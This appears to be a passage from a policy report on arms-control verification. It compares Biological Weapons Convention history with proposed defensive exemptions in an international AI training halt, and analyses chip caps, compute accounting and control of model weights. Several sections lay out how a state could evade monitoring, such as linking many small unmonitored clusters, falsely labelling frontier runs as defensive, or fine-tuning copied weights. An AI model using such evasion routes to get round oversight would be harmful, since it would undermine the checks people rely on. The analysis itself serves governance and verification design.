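The trials measured the burden of inspections better than their ability to detect cheating. They showed how long a visit takes, what it costs and whether a company can protect its trade secrets. Because the host sites were presumably lawful, the trials could show how often inspectors would raise false alarms, but not how often they would miss a weapons programme. Some cases would remain difficult in any inspection. From outside, a plant that grows a live pathogen and then kills it to make a vaccine looks much like one that grows it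 for weapons, and the clearest difference is the volume of output.

By the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the Ad Hoc Group, had produced a compromise text. It would have required states to declare their defence programmes and other relevant sites to a new organisation. The organisation's staff would have made routine visits to some declared sites, sought clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated alleged breaches if a member asked, unless the governing council stopped the investigation.

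The United States rejected the text that July. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme could hide in small, ordinary-looking laboratories that no state would declare. They also said visits would expose commercial secrets and the weak points of American defences, and that poorer states might use the agreement to attack export controls.

Supporters replied that the protocol would be worth having even if it did not find every hidden laboratory. A state that cheated would have had to either declare a site and admit visitors, or hide it and risk being caught in a violation for not declaring it. Neither choice had carried much risk before. Supporters also pointed to managed access, which lets inspectors answer a specific question while the host covers unrelated equipment or papers. OPCW inspectors already worked this way at chemical plants, and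 Britain argued from its own trials that the method could also work at biological sites.

The first American objection is strong for research but weak for production. A routine visit could not have established what a scientist planned to do with a modified strain, but visitors who could see records and equipment would have had a fair chance of noticing that a declared vaccine plant made far more than its customers needed. The concern about secrets was genuine, though three secret defence projects disclosed that September showed that the United States also had questionable work to protect. Leitenberg notes that the protocol would have required states to declare test chambers much smaller than the three the United States had left out of its CBMs. A rule requiring governments to explain such equipment would have caused some embarrassment but might also have prevented some suspicion.

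The replies have a weakness too, because the compromise text gave states many ways to delay or narrow a visit, and a routine visit that found nothing could have made a dishonest programme look more respectable. It is hard to judge whether this risk outweighed the benefits, since the OPCW's record is encouraging at declared chemical sites but not with undeclared programmes in Syria and Russia.

### The talks since 2022

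Verification then disappeared from the agenda for two decades. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, said its main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock and bringing the subject back, according to a UN transcript. The Working Group set up that year decides by consensus. By the end of its December 2025 session, members had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of August 2026, they had agreed on more than nine-tenths.

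As circulated in October 2025, the draft would set up another working group rather than create inspectors. The group would develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote checks, quick investigations of alleged breaches, and a possible new organisation.

In August 2026, the Dutch diplomat leading the talks on verification proposed new wording for what the experts should discuss. A UN transcript of the session shows that the wording follows Article I, with separate items on prohibited activities, on agents and toxins (including their quantities), and on equipment and means of delivery. CBW Events reports that nearly all of these passages are now agreed. These topics are well chosen for judging defensive claims, because quantities and delivery equipment provide the best evidence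 for telling defensive work from offensive work. But the wording does not define a protective purpose, and the experts would still have to decide what kinds of research should make inspectors suspicious.

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by building an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work, but the proposal addresses a real shortage of staff. The convention has four permanent staff, too few to read every declaration, scientific paper, patent and equipment order in the life sciences. An AI system could compare these documents and flag a laboratory whose purchases did not fit its published work.

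West Germany's foreign ministry considered a simpler version in November 1970, according to Leitenberg, an international centre that would collect published research on chemical and biological subjects as a means of verification. Nothing came of it. The centre would have received more paper than it could process. AI removes that obstacle, but secret programmes still publish little of what matters. A system trained on past intelligence judgments would also reproduce the suspicions behind them, and the governments it assessed would hardly trust it. AI would be most useful for directing human inspectors to discrepancies, which requires reliable declarations and a right to visit.

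The United States has not embraced either of these in the Working Group, where it has resisted the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the AI proposal. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Russia was also pressing for states to declare their military laboratories abroad, a proposal connected with its accusations against American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries.

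Some outside experts want the talks to cover even more. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also address AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel. Article I already applies to such weapons, but a wider search would cover many more laboratories that have legitimate reasons for their work.

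The Working Group has only five working days left, in its December session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of materials and technology among the most contested subjects, and questions whether August's progress was enough to finish on time. The passages already agreed are provisional, because members accept them on the assumption that the whole report will pass. At their annual meeting on 14–16 December, members are due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which will consider the report in 2027.

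Even if members adopted the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would not report until the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference earlier. Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process could collapse and the work of recent years might be lost. Some delegates have begun to discuss using the Geneva Protocol instead, but it covers only the use of weapons, so investigators working under it would have no clear mandate to enter a laboratory whose defensive purpose was in doubt.

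## Does the Soviet record predict abuse of defensive exemptions in an AI training halt?

Governments negotiating a training halt would probably want to continue some training for their own protection, just as members of both weapons conventions kept working with pathogens and poisons. Critics of such an exemption can point to the Soviet Biopreparat programme. The strength of that example depends on how closely AI training resembles biological research and whether other states with defence programmes behaved like the Soviet Union.

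### What states might want to exempt

The most likely candidates for a defensive exemption are alignment research, cyber defence, biodefence and military defence. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It may sometimes need new, more powerful models, because some faults might appear only in stronger models. Cyber defenders want models that find flaws in software before criminals do. A biodefence model might help design vaccines or spot an unusual outbreak in hospital records. Military defence is the vaguest candidate. It could mean guiding interceptors towards incoming missiles, but governments also use "defence" to describe intelligence analysis, war planning and nearly everything else their armed forces do.

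Even alignment research, which sounds the safest, can make models more useful and more capable. In 2017 researchers including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A laboratory with an alignment exemption could make a similar advance without intending to.

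A government could even describe all frontier development as defensive. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He may be right, but if the best defence against a powerful model is another powerful model, an exemption for defence could cover the training runs that the halt was supposed to stop.

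### The argument from history

The case against defensive exemptions can be set out in five steps:

1. The Soviet Union used the permission for defensive work to help hide a banned weapons programme.
2. Outsiders could not refute its claims, because much defensive and offensive research looks the same.
3. Defensive and offensive AI training look at least as similar, and outsiders would find them at least as hard to tell apart.
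4. States would have at least as much reason to cheat on a training halt.
5. Therefore, if a halt exempts defensive training, at least one important member will probably use the exemption as cover.

Soviet officials presented weapons work as defence, which is good evidence that a dishonest government will use a defensive excuse if it has one. But the case gives little reason to think that the Soviet government would have behaved better without that excuse. Its weapons programme was decades older than the treaty, and Biopreparat also had a civilian cover story that did not depend on the defensive exception.

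Outsiders could not refute the excuse that the work was defensive when it was research, but they could when it was production. If the visitors who toured Biopreparat in 1991 had found a line for filling bombs, they could have proved their suspicions, because no vaccine laboratory needs one.

AI may have no equivalent of the filling line, a stage that only an attacker would need. A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which can serve a defender or an attacker. Its owner can copy it quickly and put it to a new use without building anything. A biological programme becomes easier to identify as it grows, but an AI developer could finish a dangerous model without ever reaching such a stage.

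### Two scales for comparing technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, offers a more systematic way to compare AI with biology. It scores 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some in more than one period, on two scales.

The first scale, distinguishability, measures how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. The score depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

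The second scale, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors would learn about things they weren't sent to check. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft, but one at a drone factory might discover trade secrets and weaknesses in many of the host's weapons.

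When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need more intrusive inspections to catch cheating, and those inspections are more dangerous to the host state if the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail.

Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved along the scales. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

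Satellites, by contrast, did only a few specialised jobs at first, but by the 1980s armies and businesses relied on them for many purposes. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The first four rows below put Vaynman and Volpe's scores into words. The row for AI training is a rough judgment, not one of their scores.

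| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Military use | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | With difficulty | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemistry | With difficulty | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biology since 1953 | With difficulty | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without verification |
| Cyber weapons | With difficulty | Wide | Wide | Talks but no agreement |
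| Large-scale AI training | They can see a large site, but not what a run is for | Wide and growing | Wide | No agreement |

Biology and chemistry have identical scores on both scales, yet Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the dead zone and group chemistry with nuclear technology, where inspection is difficult but acceptable. Their reason is that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces, but they say the same of biological weapons. The scales therefore cannot explain why only the chemical convention has inspectors. Politics and timing probably mattered more. A low score makes an agreement harder to reach, but it does not rule out inspections, since the chemical convention has them.

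AI is in a worse position than either because armed forces already use it for many tasks. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse inspections that might expose other weapons and products. They suggest that states restrict how people use AI instead of what they possess, though they accept that governments could then respond only after the harm was done.

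Under a defensive exemption, an inspector who had established that a training run was military would still have to decide whether the army wanted to protect its own networks or break into someone else's.

### A visible cluster with a hidden purpose

Large-scale AI training is harder to hide than biological work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily it can be detected. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that a training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips, uses a great deal of power, needs cooling and depends on a few suppliers. A fermenter, by contrast, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

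A single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley writes that monitors might ask about chips, network traffic and the training workload even just to check the size of a training run. They could then learn how quickly a state can bring its computers into use and how its best laboratory works. A host that fears this kind of spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand further access.

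Daley's example is an agreement under which states must declare large training runs and let others monitor them. A halt with a defensive exemption would be harder to monitor, because monitors would have to judge a run's purpose as well as its size. They would need to see the training data, tests and plans for using the model, which are what a laboratory or an army would most want to keep secret.

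Nuclear inspectors have sometimes used an instrument to settle this sort of question. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are learning to read the internal workings of models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Even a better method might reveal everything a model could do without showing what its owner wanted it for.

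Because clusters are hard to hide, governments could also be more likely to abuse an exemption. Russia did not need the protective exception to hide its Novichok work, because it could keep the laboratories secret. A government that wanted to train a frontier model during a halt would find it much harder to hide the site, so it might be safer to declare the run and call it defensive.

### HAWK and Kimi

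Two events in 2026 show how closely attack and defence overlap in AI. The first involved HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. Cryptographers had designed HAWK to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Each lost bit of key strength halves the attacker's work, so a scheme meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

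This was a success for defence, since nobody had yet put HAWK into use. But a government could have done the same 60 hours of work, kept the weakness secret, and used it for spying once the world had adopted HAWK. The work was defensive because of what Anthropic did with the result, which inspectors watching the model's training could not have known in advance.

The second event shows that removing openly offensive material may achieve little. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained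 with the material left in and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which could matter a lot if the extra failures were on the most dangerous tasks. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because most of the skill came from a general ability to understand and write code, which a defender also needs. A state could therefore leave attack material out of an exempt run, truthfully tell inspectors so, and still end up with a strong hacking model.

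Many narrow AI systems, such as a model trained only to recognise outbreaks in hospital records, would be of little use to an attacker. But a halt would restrict training runs for large, general models, and for these, defensive and offensive work seem to overlap at least as much as they do in research on pathogens.

### Amodei's attempt to draw a line

Anthropic is already trying to separate research that makes AI more capable from other work. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capabilities progress so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model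 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026). During those two weeks, staff may use the model for other purposes, including safety research.

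Amodei's line resembles the purpose test in the weapons conventions, because whether staff may use the model depends on what they want it for. He acknowledges that using AI to improve AI ranges from writing routine code for filtering data to a future system building its own successor unaided. The hard cases will fall between these. For example, an engineer who uses the new model to find out why an older one gives false answers is doing alignment research, but the fix may also make the next model more capable. Anthropic can decide such cases internally, but governments in a halt would have to reach agreement with rivals.

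The delay also gives some idea of how much progress permitted work can sustain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and the model of future progress behind it could be badly wrong. But if the estimate is roughly right, the work that continues during the delay makes up for more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

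Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it as AI research speeds up, because it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A narrow restriction on how people use a model may therefore slow progress more than a longer delay to a single training run. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

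### Reasons to cheat

The motive to cheat on a training halt could be much stronger than the motive to keep biological weapons. Nixon gave those weapons up partly because his government saw little military use for them, and many Soviet officers also doubted their usefulness before the Soviet program expanded in the 1970s. A frontier AI model has obvious commercial and military value, and even a short lead may matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A government that continued training under an exemption for a year could overtake everyone who had stopped.

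According to Daley, a government's incentive to accept a monitored deal depends on what it believes about the race. If neither side expects a small lead to last, both gain from a deal that prevents surprises. But the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring if it thinks a lead could become permanent.

Fear of being cheated could also lead governments that start out honest to abuse a defensive exemption. Many Soviet scientists probably believed the KGB's claim that the Americans were still making biological weapons. During a halt, each side would see the other running large "defensive" projects whose purpose it could not check. Officials might reasonably conclude that they needed a bigger project of their own.

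Many supporters of a halt fear that developers will lose control of very powerful AI, which would endanger the country that trained it along with everyone else. A leader who shared this fear would have a selfish reason to comply, which is one difference from biological weapons. But leaders who thought their own scientists could control a model would not have that reason, and they are the most likely to cheat.

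### How typical was the Soviet Union?

One enormous violation is thin evidence about how states in general behave.

 The obvious comparisons are South Africa and Iraq, which also described weapons work as defence.

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. In 1981 its armed forces began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, under the military doctor Wouter Basson. The official reason was that South African troops fighting in Angola might face chemical weapons. The programme did some real protective work, including making protective suits. But scientists from its front companies told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that they had also prepared poisons to kill individual opponents of the apartheid government. Much of the evidence came from documents that police found after arresting Basson in 1997. A court acquitted him of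 all criminal charges in 2002.

Project Coast was tiny compared with Biopreparat and had no known stockpile of biological bombs. It is relevant because a different kind of government, with different enemies, also combined a real defence programme with a hidden offensive one. As in the Soviet case, the treaty's procedures did not expose the offensive work.

Iraq fits the argument less well because it was not a full member of the convention while it was building its weapons. It signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. Its claim that the research was defensive had largely collapsed by the summer of 1995, but it did not admit to filling weapons with biological agents until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected that August. Iraq is good evidence that governments claim a defensive purpose when they are caught, but it did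 not exploit a treaty exception as the other two did.

Many other countries have defence programmes and no known violation. Sweden, Canada and Germany have studied dangerous pathogens for decades. In 2025, 52 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention reported having protective programmes or measures. Most governments that say they are working on defence are probably telling the truth.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated risk depends on which countries one counts. Suppose that 30 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have run defence programmes, and that only two of them, the Soviet Union and South Africa, used theirs as cover, a rate of one in 15. If two countries mattered in an AI halt and each had a one-in-15 chance of abusing an exemption, the chance that at least one would do so is about 13 per cent. With five such countries, it is about 29 per cent.

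But these figures count only the violations that came to light, and they give the Soviet Union the same weight as Sweden. The countries that matter most in AI are great powers engaged in a race. Of the two Cold War superpowers, one ran a vast illegal programme. If each of two rivals independently had a one-in-two chance of doing the same, the chance of at least one abuse would be 75 per cent, but a sample of two is too small to support that figure either. The historical record is compatible with anything from a modest risk to a very high one, and the estimate depends mostly on which countries are used for comparison.

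### Would inspectors have made the difference?

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure may be weak evidence about an AI training halt that had them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. It contrasts the biological convention, under which defectors exposed the Soviet programme, with the nuclear and chemical agreements, whose inspectors have real powers.

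The Chemical Weapons Convention's record supports this objection. The best-known violations, in Russia and Syria, involved undeclared work, and there is no well-known case of a state using a declared protective facility to build an arsenal. An exemption with similar limits and inspections should be much harder to abuse than the one the Soviet Union had.

Inspectors still have trouble with sites they do not know about. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and international inspectors then confirmed violations. This weakness should matter less for AI because a large computing cluster is hard to hide.

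Judging purpose is harder. UN inspectors took years to agree on the purpose of Iraq's Al-Hakam plant, even though they had physical evidence, such as equipment that did not fit the cover story. Inspectors at an exempt training run could check its size, its location and perhaps its data, but the records for a model meant to defend networks might be nearly the same as those for a model meant to attack them. Inspections would greatly reduce the risk of a large undeclared run but would do less to reduce the risk of a falsely labelled one.

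### The cost of refusing

A halt with no defensive exemption might attract fewer members. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A government that shared his view would be unlikely to sign an agreement that left it unable to prepare for cheating by others. A country that stays out for this reason is under no limits, which is worse than having it join with an exemption it might abuse.

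Refusing every exemption could also slow the research that would make it safe to end the halt. Lifland wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and to prevent dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. If some faults appear only in models above the halt's ceiling, researchers confined to smaller models might never learn to correct them.

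Opponents of exemptions can reply that much protective work does not need a new frontier model. Claude Mythos Preview had already been trained when it found the weakness in HAWK, so a halt on training need not have prevented that work. Alignment researchers can also learn a lot from existing models, which they still understand poorly. This reply is convincing early in a halt, but it weakens as researchers exhaust what they can learn from older models and governments worry more about what rivals may have trained in secret.

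The drawbacks of refusing a defensive exemption are a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but they do not make abuse less likely. A negotiator could believe without contradiction that the exemption is necessary and that somebody will misuse it.

### How strong a prediction survives

The Soviet record does not show that a defensive exemption would cause a training halt to fail. Most states with defence programmes have no known violations, the Soviet Union would probably have cheated even without the exception, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to inspect Soviet laboratories. A confident forecast that an AI exemption would lead to something like Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, would rest on two cases, one very large and one small.

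A more modest prediction has better support. If an exemption depends mainly on a developer's stated purpose, at least one major participant will more likely than not stretch it to cover work that other members believe they have banned. This can happen without any plan to deceive. American officials who had no wish to rebuild a biological arsenal still approved Clear Vision, and one department later began to describe the treaty as a ban on "offensive" weapons only. AI developers would have stronger incentives to do the same, and they could often say truthfully that a more capable model was also a better defence.

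Deliberate use of an exemption to hide a large banned programme is less likely, but the risk is serious enough to plan for. It would be most likely in a country where employees cannot speak freely and outsiders cannot see the training records. Private companies in open societies would find it harder to keep such a secret, because they employ many people who can resign, talk to journalists or join a competitor. A government could remove much of that protection by classifying the work, as it might well do with any project it had declared to be for national defence.

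## How could a defensive exemption in an AI training halt be limited?

If at least one major country is likely to stretch a defensive exemption, negotiators need to limit what it could gain from that. They could refuse any exemption, or they could accept a developer's stated purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. They could also limit quantity and location, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or confine exempt work to a facility that rival governments run together. A draft treaty from 2025 includes specific numbers that can be used to test these designs.

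### What the draft treaty lets continue

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the full text of an agreement for a halt led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely.

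Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data and check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts at 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed when the halt began.

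The draft also requires anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article IV(4) lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. The annex has no exemption specifically for defence. An exempt training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight, and the article sets no upper limit. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

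Alignment researchers could therefore apply under safety evaluations, and vaccine developers under medical technology. A ministry that wanted a model to protect its networks would have to convince the director-general that the model was safe, and its government's main rival could still veto the project. Safety is a better test than defence in one respect, because it concerns what a model could do, regardless of why its owner wants it. But Scher and colleagues chose FLOP limits because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. In practice, the veto would be the main limit on exemptions. It should work well while the two governments distrust each other, although they could trade approvals for each other's preferred projects.

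Much defensive work, such as finding the weakness in HAWK, would need no exception because the draft lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models available then would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is now dated because AI companies are automating their own research, as Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A halt that began today might require monitoring how people use models as well as how they train them.

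The draft also allows lighter checks at sites that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Armed forces have computers they don't use for AI, and few would let a rival inspect all of them. But if a cluster gets lighter checks because it belongs to the armed forces, it already has a kind of defensive exemption, with no limit on its size.

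### Four designs

| Design | What a cheater could still do | What honest defenders lose | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Train in secret, or spread a run over many small clusters | Any new protective model above the ban line | Where chips are, and whether they are training |
| Stated purpose | Train a frontier model openly and call it defensive | Very little | The developer's intentions, through data, code and plans |
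| Purpose, with limits on quantity and site | Misuse a modest run, or copy the model and adapt it elsewhere | Large models and fast responses | Chip numbers, running time, copies of the model, and purpose |
| Jointly run facility | Take home methods or a copy of the model, or obstruct other members' projects | Secrecy from rivals | All work at the facility, and the absence of large runs elsewhere |

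Refusing every exemption makes inspection simplest, because any training run above the threshold is a violation, whatever purpose its owner claims. A government could still try to hide chips, for example by secretly linking 625 clusters of 16 chips, each too small to need monitoring. If the links worked perfectly, those 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Real links are slower, and the draft forbids both linking small clusters this way and research that would make it easier. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) nevertheless lists better distributed training among the developments that could make a halt unenforceable. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

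Scher and colleagues consider the objection that societies should build defences against dangerous AI instead of halting it. They reply that some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them. They also argue that even where defenders win in the long run, attackers may have capable AI before anyone has repaired vulnerable systems. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it doesn't show that defenders should have no exemption. If that gap is dangerous, defenders have a reason to want strong models early.

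### Ten thousand chips or thirty-one

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. With that rounded to a week, the total FLOP is roughly the number of H100s divided by 16, times the number of weeks, times 10²².

Suppose a government declares that a site with 10,000 H100s is for defence, under a treaty that has only a purpose test. In 26 weeks the site could perform 625 × 26 × 10²², or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 160 times the ban line. Even if inspectors knew the exact size of the run, they would have no grounds for objecting unless they could show that its declared purpose was false. Adding a types and quantities test would help only a little. Testing a protective mask takes a few grams of agent, but there is no standard for how much computation a defensive model needs, and its developer can nearly always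 say that more would make it better.

Now suppose the treaty also limits the site to 10²⁴ FLOP a year. The 10,000 chips would use up the allowance in about 27 hours and would have to stand idle for the rest of the year. If the operators kept running them, inspectors who visited once a quarter might find that the site had used about 80 times its yearly allowance since their last visit.

A site built to match the ceiling needs only about 31 chips, which together perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a year of continuous use. Its operators could lie about the purpose of their work, but they could not go far over the ceiling without bringing in more chips, which inspectors can count.

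| H100s at the site | Time to use up 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP possible in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | About a year | 5 × 10²³ |
| 124 | About 13 weeks | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | About 27 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

A treaty therefore has to cap the chips as well as the computation, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention caps the volume of reaction vessels as well as the amount of agent. A cap on chips gives the other members months to notice a violation, instead of the hours they would have if the treaty capped only computation.

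Keeping a site this small would slow honest defenders. If a new threat appeared, a 31-chip site would need a year to complete a full-sized run in response. A site with 124 chips would need about 13 weeks, but if it ran illegally all year, it could do about four times the computation it was allowed. The ceiling in this example also permits no run larger than an ordinary laboratory could carry out with the inspectors' approval, so it would be of little use to researchers studying faults that appear only in bigger models. Raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP a year would require about 310 chips, and the size of a possible violation would grow in proportion.

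A cap on the defensive site's chips is useful even though the draft lets far larger data centres go on running existing models. Those data centres could switch to training, but any large training run there would be a violation, so inspectors need only tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could largely prevent it. Training is lawful at a defensive site, so detecting it wouldn't reveal a violation, and the number of chips matters more. The chemical convention similarly lets commercial plants have much larger reactors than the one facility allowed to make nerve agent in bulk.

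A yearly ceiling needs supporting rules. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett, describes budgets that limit how many operations a developer may use in a period and that reset when the period ends. A developer could get around the limit by training a model up to it in December and continuing to train the same model in January. The treaty should therefore count all the computation that goes into each model over its lifetime, including any inherited from an older model.

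Inspectors could then keep accounts much as they do for chemicals. Thirty-one chips running all year provide about 270,000 chip-hours. If the declared runs add up to only 200,000 and the power records show no long shutdown, the operator has to account for the other 70,000. The draft would also let inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the reported result.

### A model is not used up

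These accounts fail once training produces a model. A laboratory that uses up a kilogram of nerve agent in mask tests has to make more before it can do anything else with the chemical. A trained model is still there after any number of uses, and its owner can copy it. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads many copies across different chips and saves earlier versions. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

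Running the finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 chips or more can run on a few. Fine-tuning, or further training, can change the model's purpose, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For a defensive model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 10²² FLOP. Under the draft treaty, a government with a smuggled copy could do this work on 16 unmonitored chips in about a week, without seeking approval.

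A limit on training therefore has to come with control over the weights. One solution is to keep the weights inside the monitored facility and let hospitals, banks and software companies send questions to the model. Defenders would still get help, and the operator could refuse requests that looked like attacks. Armed forces would probably reject this arrangement, because outsiders could learn what worried them and perhaps cut off their access in a crisis. Even for civilian use, the protection is only partial, because the developer could copy the weights before the monitors secured them. Barnett thinks this would be much easier for a developer than for an outside thief.

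### A ceiling that loosens by itself

A tonne of nerve agent will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but the same amount of computation can train a more capable model each year because researchers find better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Even at the lowest figure, a fixed limit would soon become ineffective. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Holding capability steady would require shrinking the 31-chip site to about ten chips after one year and one chip after three. At the highest figure, the limit would become almost entirely ineffective within the first year.

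The draft treaty tries to slow this progress by banning research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Chip limits alone would not be enough. Barnett's earlier paper found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models had needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. The draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored. However, the computation used to develop new ideas has been rising, so chip limits may slow future progress more than these cases suggest.

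A defensive exemption is riskier if it lets researchers develop new methods, since alignment research can also yield cheaper ways to train dangerous models. The draft's list of approved techniques would prevent this in any run above 10²² FLOP, but it would also stop some of the most useful alignment research, which needs new training methods. A sensible compromise would let exempt researchers test unlisted methods in small runs, with inspectors reviewing the results before anyone used the methods in a larger run or published them.

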